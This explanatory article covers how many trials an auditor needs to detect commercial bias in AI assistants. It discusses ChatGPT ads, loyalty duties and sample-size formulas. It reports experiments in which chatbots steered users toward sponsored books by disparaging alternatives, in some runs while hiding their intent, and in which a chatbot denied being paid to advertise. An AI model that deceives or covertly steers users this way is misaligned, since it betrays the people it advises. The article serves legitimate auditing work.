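# How many trials it takes to detect commercial bias in AI assistants whose answers vary

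## What a loyalty audit tests, and the statistics it uses

A loyalty audit tests whether an AI assistant's advice serves the person who asked or an undisclosed commercial interest. Millions of people ask assistants such as ChatGPT what to buy or where to stay, and some of the companies behind these assistants sell advertising. An auditor asks the assistant such questions many times, with and without a commercial interest at work, and compares the answers.

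The method is a kind of algorithm audit. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes these audits as querying a system repeatedly and systematically to infer how it works inside. Auditors often do this through test accounts with an invented user profile and history. They usually have no better option, because the law and uncooperative platforms prevent most of them from accessing the model and its data, according to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026).

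Loyalty audits are hard because an assistant's answers vary even without commercial bias. The same question asked twice can produce two different hotel recommendations, even if nobody paid for either. An auditor has to distinguish a small bias from chance, and whether that is possible depends largely on the number of trials. Each trial consists of one question put to the assistant and one scored answer.

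### How advice can lean towards a seller

Steering means shifting advice towards a product because someone other than the user profits. If a traveller asks for a hotel in Lisbon, an assistant that favours one chain can name it in more of its answers than it otherwise would. It can also list the same hotels but put the chain first, or keep the order but describe the chain's rooms warmly and give each rival one flat line. Or it can leave out a cheaper hotel of the same quality. Omission is probably the hardest of these to notice, because the traveller never sees the missing hotel.

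Each form of bias needs its own measurement. Auditors can count how often the chain appears, record its average rank, have people or another model rate the tone, and check the answer against a list of available hotels. An audit that only counts mentions would miss bias that appears only in tone.

Steering changes the assistant's advice, while an advertisement beside the answer may leave the advice exactly as it would have been. If the company labels the ad as sponsored and sets it apart, the user can discount it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveys company policies and finds that they differ in how far they separate ads from answers. Google puts ads above, below and, in some markets, inside its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant Claude free of ads and of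 product placements that the user did not ask for.

Language models can steer users toward a sponsor's product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 leading models, in which the operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight. Most of the models recommended that flight, although it cost roughly twice as much. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the result shows how models respond to such instructions but not whether any company gives them.

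### ChatGPT's ads and OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free tier and the low-cost Go tier. In its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company pledged that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimizes answers to be most helpful to the user.

Any audit result needs a date, because ChatGPT's advertising programme has grown fast since then and its rules keep changing. By October it reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), and on 31 August OpenAI had reported advertising revenue at an annualised rate of $1 billion. In February OpenAI kept ads away from health topics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according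 to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). Ads have also begun to reach logged-out users, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users*.

As of November 2026 the ads still appear below the response. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system selects an ad using the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, hints from the advertiser and, if the user has personalization switched on, signals from the user's wider ChatGPT history. Advertisers then compete in a second-price auction that weights each bid by how well the ad fits the conversation, and the runner-up's bid helps set the price the winner pays. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, and OpenAI suggests a starting maximum of $3 to $5 a click.

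According to EconoTimes, one language model interprets the chat and proposes ads, an auction tool sets their placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction to each ad. These steps use models and code separate from the system that generates the answer.

This separation makes the pledge more believable, since the result of an auction has no obvious route into the reply, but it does not settle the question. The account of the architecture is OpenAI's own, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* raises the possibility that a company trains or fine-tunes the answering model with advertising revenue in mind, which separate code would not rule out. There is little outside evidence. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that Lurie and colleagues ran 91 test accounts, collected 3,602 ads and found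 them clearly separated from the text of the answers. That finding concerns only the placement of the ads, so the answers above them could still have shifted.

An outsider can still test the pledge by treating it as the hypothesis that, for the same question, kind of user and model version, ChatGPT recommends a company's product equally often whether or not OpenAI could earn advertising money from that company. OpenAI lets Free users switch ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. An auditor could, for example, open two sets of matching Free accounts, switch ads off in one set and ask both the same questions. The ads-on and ads-off conditions are the arms of the experiment.

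Other comparisons are weaker. Subscribers to more expensive plans, such as Plus and Pro, see no ads, but they may also get a different model. Comparing answers with ads to answers without them has a similar problem. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) analysed 50,006 commercial prompts, and the quarter that drew ads presumably differ in subject from the rest, so their answers would differ regardless of the ads.

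If the model had learned to favour advertisers in every account, even comparing the two sets of Free accounts would show no difference. To detect this bias, the auditor would have to compare answers from before and after a company starts to advertise, and assume that OpenAI did not update the model in between.

### The duty of loyalty

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), defines the legal duty of loyalty as a requirement to act in users' best interests within the scope of the delegated task, "free from undisclosed conflicts of interest". The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy an AI agent, since software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages with.

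Genasci Smith and colleagues derive four obligations from it. Companies should disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions. They must not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They should use the data the agent gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses. They should also obtain the user's consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

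A loyalty audit tests the rule against steering. The brief gives the example of a software travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. The proposal covers only agents that act on a user's behalf with delegated authority, so a chatbot that only suggests a hotel falls outside it. It would begin with regulated sectors such as health care and finance, and would need new legislation or regulation to take effect. The standard can still be used to judge a chatbot's advice, and the word "materially" matters to an auditor because it implies that some biases are too small to count.

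Genasci Smith and colleagues would not leave enforcement to private lawsuits, because users cannot see a breach and each person's loss is usually minor.

### Why a single user cannot do the auditor's work

An experiment from the University of Michigan illustrates how little users see. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that put ads in its answers. Their software assigned a topic to each conversation, built a profile of the user from the chat, picked one of ten candidate products at random and instructed the model to work it into the reply. The slides for the published version, *Ads That Talk Back*, show a case in which a user asked for help with a personal website and the chatbot put a LinkedIn address in the code as a placeholder link.

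The researchers recruited 179 people and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each person used a version without ads, a version with unlabelled ads, or a version whose answers carried a small "Sponsored" link. Each version ran on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which made six groups of 28 to 31 people.

Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of the people who received ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognized them as advertising. Even with the "Sponsored" link, 49% noticed no ads. One participant wrote, "I couldn't really tell whether it was advertising or not". Participants rated the answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the answers without ads. When one participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no.

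These figures need some caution because each group had only thirty people and both models are now old. But the chatbot advertised in every answer that was even remotely relevant to the product, and Tang and colleagues point out that users might find rarer ads even harder to identify. Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the ads. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the advertising chatbot scored 62.2% and the plain one 64.6%, and on most of the other tests the two scored about the same.

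The participants were not looking for ads, and a suspicious user would surely spot more of them. But when an assistant recommends a hotel chain, even a suspicious user cannot see what it would have recommended if nobody stood to profit. A good chain will appear in honest answers too, so only a comparison over many answers can show that it appears too often.

### Twenty-three answers out of a hundred

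Suppose an assistant with no commercial interest recommends a certain hotel chain in 20% of its answers to travellers. An auditor knows this baseline rate from a very large number of earlier trials. The chain then starts to advertise with the company that runs the assistant. The auditor asks 100 new questions, and the assistant recommends the chain in 23 of its answers, compared with the 20 expected from the baseline. The auditor must now judge whether the assistant has begun to steer travellers towards the chain.

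The auditor starts with the null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed and the true rate is still 20%. If the answers are independent, the count then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a weighted coin. Its average is 100 × 0.20 = 20, and its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is √(100 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 4. Three extra recommendations are less than one standard deviation, and an unbiased assistant would produce 23 or more in about 26% of such audits.

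Statisticians call that 26% the p-value. It is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed. It is easy to mistake for the probability that the assistant is honest, but the calculation already assumes honesty. Because an honest assistant could easily produce this result, an auditor who reported a bias on this evidence would risk a false alarm, a report of bias where there is none.

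To keep that risk under control, auditors choose a cut-off before they collect any answers. By convention they accept a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. In this example the cut-off is then 28: an unbiased assistant reaches 28 or more recommendations in 3.4% of audits, whereas 27 or more would happen in 5.6%. (An auditor who also wants to report suspiciously low counts needs a stricter rule, 29 or more or else 11 or fewer.)

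So 23 falls well short. That does not clear the assistant, though, because the test can also fail in the other direction. Suppose that the advertising deal really did lift the chain's rate from 20% to 23%. The effect size is then 3 percentage points, and an audit of 100 questions would still reach the cut-off only about 14% of the time. In the other 86% the auditor would miss a bias that exists. The chance of detecting a bias of a given size is the power of the test, and it rises steeply with the size of the bias:

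| True rate after the deal | Chance that 100 answers reach the cut-off of 28 |
|---|---|
| 20% (no bias) | 3% (false alarm) |
| 23% | 14% |
| 26% | 36% |
| 29% | 62% |
| 32% | 83% |

Auditors usually aim for a power of 80%. With 100 questions, they reach that only when the bias is at least about 12 points, enough to raise the chain's share of recommendations from 20% to about 32%. More trials make the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had asked 1,000 questions and found the chain in 230 answers, the share would be the same 23%, but an unbiased assistant would reach that count only about 1% of the time.

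In practice the auditor doesn't know the baseline and has to estimate it from a second arm, such as the Free accounts with ads switched off. The count in that arm also varies by chance. With 100 answers in each arm, the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is about 5.7 instead of 4, so a gap of three recommendations is even weaker evidence of bias.

The arithmetic also treats the answers as independent draws at one fixed rate, but real assistants don't fully meet those conditions. The simplest source of variation is sampling. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same question from the same account can produce a different hotel recommendation. With personalization, an assistant adapts its answer to information it has or infers about the user, such as income or home town, so the chain's honest rate may differ between users. Memory carries details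 from earlier conversations into later ones, so an auditor who asks about hotels a hundred times from one account may, by the end, be measuring the effect of their own questions.

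## How large a bias must be to matter to users

If a hotel chain's share of recommendations rises from 20% to 23%, travellers lose little when its rooms are as good as its rivals' and cost the same, but some lose a lot when the rooms cost $100 more a night. An auditor therefore has to decide what kind of effect to measure, and the smallest effect worth detecting, before calculating how many trials to run.

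### Four measures of effect

The change in recommendation rate is the easiest measure to collect because it requires only the assistant's answers. It is the share of answers that recommend the product when a commercial interest is present, minus the share when it is absent. Users don't always take advice, however, so an auditor may prefer to measure the change in what they choose, which requires human participants or purchase records. Extra money paid is the difference in price between what users buy with the commercial interest present and what they buy without it. Loss of quality is the difference in how well those purchases serve them, judged for example by independent hotel ratings or, for a drug, by clinical guidelines.

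A commercial bias costs users an average of r × f × d extra per decision, where r is the change in recommendation rate, f is the fraction of users who follow the recommendation, and d is the price difference between the advertised product and the one it displaces.

Suppose an assistant shifts 2% of its recommendations to a hotel that costs $20 more, and every traveller books what it recommends. The average extra cost is 0.02 × $20 = $0.40 per decision, or $4 million over ten million decisions. That cost falls entirely on about 200,000 travellers, who each pay $20 more. If only half of all travellers follow the advice, the average falls to 20 cents and the total to $2 million.

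If bias shifts recommendations by 2 percentage points to a hotel that costs $20 more, travellers pay an average of 40 cents more. A 20-point shift to a hotel that costs $2 more has the same average cost. An auditor who counts recommendations would rate the second bias as ten times larger, and would find it far more easily because small shifts take many more trials to detect. A chain with cheaper rooms could also pay for a shift that saves travellers money. Price alone doesn't show whether a traveller is worse off. If the hotel that costs $20 more is worth $15 more to the person who stays there, the real loss is $5, and if it is worth $30 more, there is no loss.

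Three experiments from 2026 give an idea of how large these effects can get and how far the measures can diverge. In all three, the researchers supplied the commercial influence themselves, as an instruction, an ad or a line of sales copy. The results therefore show what effects are possible but don't measure how biased the assistants on the market are.

### Steering people towards sponsored books

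In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to each pick one book from a catalogue of Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person under no influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Random marking also meant that the sponsored books were, on average, no better or more expensive than the rest.

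There were five groups of about 400 people. The first used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of its results. The second used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and the third used a chatbot with instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored books. The fourth used the persuading chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the fifth used a version with instructions to hide what it was doing.

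| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

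Persuasion raised the rate at which users chose sponsored books by almost 39 percentage points over search. The warning and labels lowered that rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. When Salvi and colleagues analysed the conversations, they found that disparaging the alternatives was more closely associated with a sponsored choice than praising the sponsored book. The models added caveats to the other titles or described them briefly and flatly. The association is only a correlation, because the models picked their own tactics in each conversation. Still, an auditor who rates only how warmly an assistant describes the advertiser's product could miss much of the steering.

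The experiment also roughly tested how much participants valued the book they had chosen, by letting them keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the models had convinced participants, reasoning that people who had merely given in to the chatbot would have taken the cash.

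That reading seems too confident. Persuasion changed the choice of only about 39 in 100 participants. If those people had been 10 percentage points less willing to keep their book, the rate for the whole group would have dropped by only about 4 points, which an experiment with 400 people per group would probably have missed. Most participants also preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few of them can have cared much about their choice.

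The researchers then told everyone about the sponsorship and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. The books had not changed, so the drop presumably reflects how people felt about the influence, or about the researchers' description of it.

Salvi and colleagues chose group sizes that would let them detect a difference of about 10 points in the choice of sponsored books. Ten points was therefore their smallest effect of interest, the smallest bias that a test is designed to detect, and the experiment is less informative about smaller effects. The neutral chatbot's 26.8% was not significantly higher than the search engine's 22.4%, but a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published standard errors runs from about −1.6 to +10.4 points, so moving from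 search to chat could have no effect or a substantial one. If the true effect were 4.4 points, it would change 440,000 choices in ten million purchases.

### Drug ads that changed the advice but not its quality

Advice can shift towards an advertiser and still be good advice. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports an experiment that Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published in The Lancet Digital Health in November. They gave 33 patient cases, written by physicians, to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models saw the cases alone in one arm and immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug ad in the other. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a summary for doctors, adds that the models chose among four drugs and that the ad described its product without asking for a recommendation.

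Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the ad and 35% without it. The average shift was almost 13 points, but it varied widely between models. According to Jeannot, the three Gemini models shifted by more than 20 points and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and drug, the advertised drug went from 0% of choices to 100%. Two of these involved the heart-failure drug dapagliflozin. An auditor who reported only the average would wrongly accuse some models of bias and greatly understate it in others.

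A quality score would have detected little of this, because the ads mostly shifted the models' recommendations among clinically appropriate treatments. Shryock reports no clear rise in recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The models' written explanations also revealed little, since in a subset of free-text answers they mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time.

Omar and colleagues did not examine costs, prescriptions or health outcomes, so it is unknown whether patients would have been worse off. In their tests, the models also read the ad as part of the question, whereas OpenAI says that ad selection in ChatGPT is separate from the system that writes the answer. If so, ads in ChatGPT may not be able to influence answers in the way the researchers tested.

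Costs can also change while medical quality stays the same. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which Sato and colleagues constructed more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios and asked five models to recommend a drug product. Each scenario specified the active ingredient, so the models only had to choose among products containing it. An average of 5.5 approved products contained the ingredient, but a single product received 97.5% of the first choices, and it was usually a well-known brand. When the researchers replaced the real mix of prescriptions with the models' choices, projected annual costs rose by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total, a difference that a score based only on the active ingredient would not have shown.

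Wanjek mentions no ads in that study, so it is evidence of brand preference, not steering. In a loyalty audit, the same preference would appear in both arms and cancel out. It would still make steering harder to measure, because a brand that already gets 97.5% of recommendations can gain at most 2.5 percentage points.

### Measuring influence by raising the price

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) avoids this ceiling. The paper studies how strongly a seller's wording influences a model that shops for a user. It starts with two products that match in price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, then adds one sentence, called a cue, to the description of one of them. An example is "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers".

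The model sees both products and recommends one. The product with the cue comes first in half of the trials, because a tendency to pick the first option could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the cue. Each product in the pair has the cue equally often. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the best-seller sentence in all 144 trials.

The researchers then repeat the trials with that product's price raised by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%, keeping the other product's price the same. As the gap grows, the model begins to switch to the cheaper product. The cue's price-equivalent is the premium at which the model picks the cued product half the time. That point usually falls between two tested prices, so the researchers estimate it by drawing a straight line between the results on either side. The best-seller sentence had a price-equivalent of 12.9%, or about $17 on a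 $130 pair of headphones.

Each cue took 1,152 trials, with 24 repetitions for each of six product pairs at each of eight price levels. The whole audit took 113,472 trials across seven models.

A simple model of choice shows why a price rise brings back information that the choice rate loses. Suppose that the probability of choosing the cued product is

1 / (1 + e^−(c − b × g))

where c is the pull of the cue, g is the price premium in percent and b is the AI model's sensitivity to price. At equal prices g is zero, so the probability depends only on c, and it flattens out near 100%. A cue with c = 5 wins 99.3% of the time and a cue with c = 10 wins 99.995%. In 144 trials an auditor would expect about 143 wins for one and 144 for the other, which is no basis for telling them apart. But the probability falls to one half when b × g equals c, so the price-equivalent is c / b. If b is 0.5, the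 weaker cue is worth a premium of 10% and the stronger one 20%.

Buecheler and colleagues found gaps of this kind in practice. In GPT-4o's choices between headphones, six cue conditions won at least 95% of the trials at equal prices, yet their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Four of the results show how poorly the two measures can agree:

| Sentence added to the product | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
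|---|---|---|
| Best-seller claim with 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Neutral factual sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | 72% | 22.3% |

(In the last test, the rival product carried the same fact in its negative form, that one buyer in ten returns it.)

At equal prices, the claim about low stock won almost every time, but it lost most of its effect at the first small price rise. The claim about satisfied buyers won less often at equal prices but kept working at much higher ones. An auditor with only the choice rates at equal prices would rank the low-stock claim as the larger bias, which is the wrong order for a buyer who worries about overpaying. More trials at equal prices would not correct the mistake. The formula above would not produce this reversal with a single value of b, so the model's choices are more complicated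 than the formula assumes.

Price-equivalents have their own weakness, because they combine the effect of a cue with the model's sensitivity to price. "Recommended by audio experts" offset a price difference of 19.8% for GPT-4o and only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. Sonnet also favoured the recommended product at equal prices, but it reacted strongly to price. Amazon's small Nova Micro model barely reacted to price, and with some cues it kept choosing the cued product at more than twice the price. An auditor therefore needs a control in which neither product has a cue and only the price differs.

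The figures are also fairly coarse. The value of the best-seller sentence ranged from 10% to over 26% across the six pairs of headphones. Buecheler and colleagues treat anything below 3% as too small for the method to resolve, and they recommend trusting the ranking of cues and rough size bands rather than the exact percentages.

A seller's sentence isn't steering by the company that runs the assistant, and some cues carry real information, since a buyer may reasonably care what 10,000 other customers chose. But an auditor could adapt the method by pasting two hotel listings into the question and raising the price of the advertiser's hotel step by step, in accounts with ads on and with ads off. If the assistant stops recommending the hotel at a premium of $3 a night with ads off and $15 with ads on, the commercial interest is worth $12 a night. That is how much more the advertiser could charge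 with ads on before losing the recommendation. Travellers would not necessarily lose $12, because their loss depends on what the hotels really charge.

### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

The auditor has to choose the smallest effect of interest before collecting any answers. Otherwise they could pick one that makes the results look alarming or harmless. Statistics can't determine this number, because it depends on what the assistant owes its users, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

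An auditor can base the threshold on the harm to individual users. Suppose an average loss of $2 per booking is enough to matter, and the advertised hotel costs $20 more than the one it displaces. If travellers follow the advice, the smallest effect of interest is $2 / $20, or 10 percentage points. A bias of that size takes fairly few trials to detect, and the limit is easy to explain to travellers.

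A company could stay just below the limit and still take a lot of money from users. A 9-point shift would cost $1.80 per booking, or $18 million over ten million bookings. The average also understates the harm to travellers who receive the altered recommendation. Each of them pays $20 more rather than the $2 average, and $20 matters more to a traveller with little money. An auditor who adopts the single-user standard should probably concentrate on decisions where one bad recommendation is expensive, such as insurance or medical treatment, and base the limit on the harm to the people who are steered.

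Adding up the harm across all users gives a much stricter limit, which covers a company that takes a little from every user. If a total harm of $1 million matters, and users make ten million decisions with $20 at stake in each, then the smallest effect of interest is $1 million / (10 million × $20), or half a percentage point.

An assistant owes a duty of loyalty to each user, but a limit on total harm depends on how many other users there are. With a $20 price gap and a limit of $1 million, an assistant whose users make a hundred million decisions reaches the limit after a shift of 0.05 percentage points. A start-up whose users make 100,000 decisions could redirect half of its recommendations before reaching it, although it would be treating each customer far worse. Total harm is therefore a better guide to which assistants a regulator should audit first than to whether a given assistant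 is loyal. It is also hard to apply, because the auditor needs usage figures that the company may not publish, and the limit may be smaller than any shift an affordable audit can detect. In that case the auditor should report how much harm could have gone unnoticed. With the same price gap and ten million decisions, an audit designed to detect a 2-point shift could easily miss a total loss of $3 million.

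The strictest view is that any paid influence breaches loyalty, however little it harms the user. A travel agent who takes a secret commission has betrayed the customer even if the hotel is excellent. Medical journals apply a similar principle to advertising. EBSCO, a company that sells medical reference tools, cites the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' recommendation that journals not sell ads meant to appear beside editorial content about the same product. The rule applies without proof that any reader was misled. The debriefed book buyers also offer some support for the strict view, because some who had been happy to keep a book turned against it when they learned about the sponsorship.

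No audit can show that an effect is exactly zero. With enough trials, an auditor would also detect differences of a tenth of a percentage point that harm no one and might come from an unnoticed mismatch between the accounts rather than from advertising. These are serious problems for the test but weak objections to the principle that any commercial bias matters. An auditor who holds that principle should measure recommendation rates, since a shift counts even when price and quality stay the same, and should set the smallest effect of interest as low as the budget allows. If the audit finds nothing, the auditor should report no sign of a bias of, say, 2 percentage points or more, rather than call the assistant unbiased.

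The choice also depends on which promise or rule the auditor is testing. OpenAI's pledge that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers contains no exception for small or harmless influence, so the strict view fits it best. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty that forbids steering that materially undermines users' interests. To apply it, an auditor would have to estimate how much money or quality users lose when recommendations shift, and defend a limit on that loss. A 2-point shift towards an equally good hotel at the same price would break OpenAI's pledge but probably not the proposed duty.

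## How many trials one comparison needs

An auditor must choose two arms to compare before calculating how many answers it takes to detect a 2-point bias. If the arms differ in anything besides the commercial interest, the measured bias will include the effect of that difference. Auditors can swap brand names in otherwise identical descriptions, switch a commercial interest on and off, or compare accounts that show ads with accounts that don't.

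### Swapping brand names

In a brand swap, the assistant sees several product descriptions that differ only in name, so price and specification can't explain its choice. If a famous name wins more often than the others, the name must be the reason. The method is cheap to run, but it can't distinguish steering from a preference the model learned in training.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested models' brand preferences using skincare products. In each trial, a model chose among ten products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. A model with no preference would pick the real brand about 10% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash picked it in all 670 valid trials, although the experiment involved no sponsor. Yet Chu and Hou estimate that an invented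 brand needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher to win half of its head-to-head comparisons.

The effect is less extreme with full product pages. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked four models to rank five pages for each of 24 shopping questions, and changed only the names on one page. They put every page in every position equally often. The altered page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, so the real name moved the page up 0.44 positions on average. Blanking out the names does not fully hide the brand, since the models still guessed it correctly 38% of the time when asked whose page it was.

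A preference for known brands can be sensible. An invented company has no track record, and a traveller might reasonably pay a little more for a hotel chain with a reputation to protect. The gap in a brand swap can therefore come from real quality, a habit learned in training, or steering, and the auditor cannot tell which.

Open questions without a second arm have the same weakness. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put more than 2,000 questions on ten topics to GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They found consistent preferences across different kinds of user, with GPT and Gemini clearly favouring American brands and places. This design cannot show whether money played any part in those preferences.

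### Switching the commercial interest on and off

The cleanest of the three comparisons uses the same brands in both arms and changes only the commercial interest, so real quality and learned preferences cancel out. A researcher with direct access to a model can do this by adding a sentence to its instructions, for example that the booking site earns a commission from one hotel chain.

The sentence about money also mentions the chain, and a mention alone can shift the assistant's choice, as the neutral factual sentence did in Buecheler and colleagues' experiments. The control arm should therefore name the same chain in a sentence of similar length, without mentioning money.

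Some studies of sponsorship have no control arm. *Just Ask for a Table*, by Maier and colleagues, is the May 2026 replication of Wu and colleagues' flight experiment. It offered each model two flights to Mumbai with comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of 1,000 trials.

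The instructions mentioned the sponsorship in every trial, so the 47% rate doesn't isolate the effect of steering. Steering probably explains most of it, since an honest adviser would rarely pick a similar flight at twice the price, but measuring how much would require a second arm without the sponsorship. The rate fell to 1% when the user asked for a neutral comparison table first. Those trials aren't a proper control, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight.

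### Comparing accounts with and without ads

An auditor of a consumer app such as ChatGPT cannot edit the hidden instructions, so they have to work with accounts. Comparing existing accounts would confuse the effects of advertising with the effects of their owners' traits. The audit by Lurie and colleagues found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online, and OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. An assistant that adapts to income or age might recommend cheaper hotels to one group for reasons unrelated to advertising.

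Matching Free accounts avoid this problem if the auditor randomly chooses which of them switch ads off. Even then, the two settings may differ in some way that outsiders can't see. To check for this, the auditor can also measure how often the assistant recommends a hotel chain that doesn't advertise. If turning ads on raises the advertiser's recommendation rate by 3 percentage points and the other chain's by 1, the estimate of steering is 2 percentage points. The other chain's rate should come from questions where the advertiser doesn't compete, because steering users towards one hotel in Lisbon makes the assistant recommend its local rivals less often. Adding the second chain requires four groups of trials instead of two, with nearly twice as many trials in each.

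More trials reduce only chance error, so if the two arms differ for reasons unrelated to ads, a larger sample makes an auditor more likely to report steering that isn't there. Suppose an auditor compares ad-supported accounts, which recommend the chain in 22% of answers, with a paid plan that recommends it in 20% only because it uses a different model. With 291 answers per arm, the auditor would wrongly report steering in about 9% of audits. That rises to 80% with 6,507 per arm and almost 100% with 25,580.

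### The sample-size formula

The number of trials a sound comparison needs depends on the recommendation rates in the two arms, the false-alarm rate and the power. Let p₁ be the recommendation rate without the commercial interest, p₂ the rate with it, d the difference between them and n the number of answers in each arm.

An answer either recommends the chain or doesn't, so the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. The variances of two independent averages add up, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set out. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference, is therefore

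SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

To keep false alarms at 5%, the auditor reports a bias only if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Statisticians write this cut-off as z_α/2. The true difference has to lie some way beyond the cut-off, because otherwise chance would pull half of the measurements back below it. For a power of 80% the extra distance, z_β, is 0.84 standard errors, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So d must equal (z_α/2 + z_β) × SE, and solving for n gives

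n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

The number of trials needed per arm is the sum of the two arms' variances for a single answer, multiplied by a constant that depends on how strict the test is, and divided by the square of the difference between the arms. The constant is about 7.85 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, where the variances are 0.16 and 0.1875, takes 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or 1,091 trials per arm.

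| Rise from a 20% baseline | Trials per arm | Trials in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 291 | 582 |
| 5 points | 1,091 | 2,182 |
| 2 points | 6,507 | 13,014 |
| 1 point | 25,580 | 51,160 |

Because the formula divides by d², detecting a bias half as large takes about four times as many trials. Detecting the hotel chain's rise from 20% to 23% would take 2,940 answers per arm, and detecting a bias at the limit of half a percentage point, based on total harm, would take about 101,400. The average shift in the drug-ad experiment, from 35% to 47.6%, needs only 236 independent answers per arm.

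The other inputs matter less. Raising the power from 80% to 90% adds a third to the number of trials. Detecting a 2-point rise takes 9,804 trials per arm when the baseline is 50%, where answers vary most, and 1,139 when it is 2%. The formula assumes independent answers and a single test, so a study with related trials or tests of many brands needs more trials.

### What pairing saves

The table applies when the two arms get different questions. If the auditor asks every question in both arms and compares the two answers to each, differences between the questions no longer add noise, and the comparison can take far fewer trials.

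Suppose an unbiased assistant recommends the chain in 80% of its answers to a quarter of the questions and never in answer to the rest, perhaps because those travellers want campsites. The overall baseline is 20%. Steering then raises the 80% to 88%, which lifts the overall rate to 22%. If the auditor asks each question once per arm, 4.4% of the pairs will contain the chain only with the commercial interest on, and 2.4% only with it off. In all other pairs the two answers agree. The number of pairs needed is

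n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (D − d²) / d²

where D is the share of pairs that disagree, here 6.8%. The result is 1,327 pairs, or 2,654 answers instead of 13,014. If every question had the same 20% chance of producing the chain, D would be 33.2% and pairing would save nothing. An auditor can estimate D from a small pilot.

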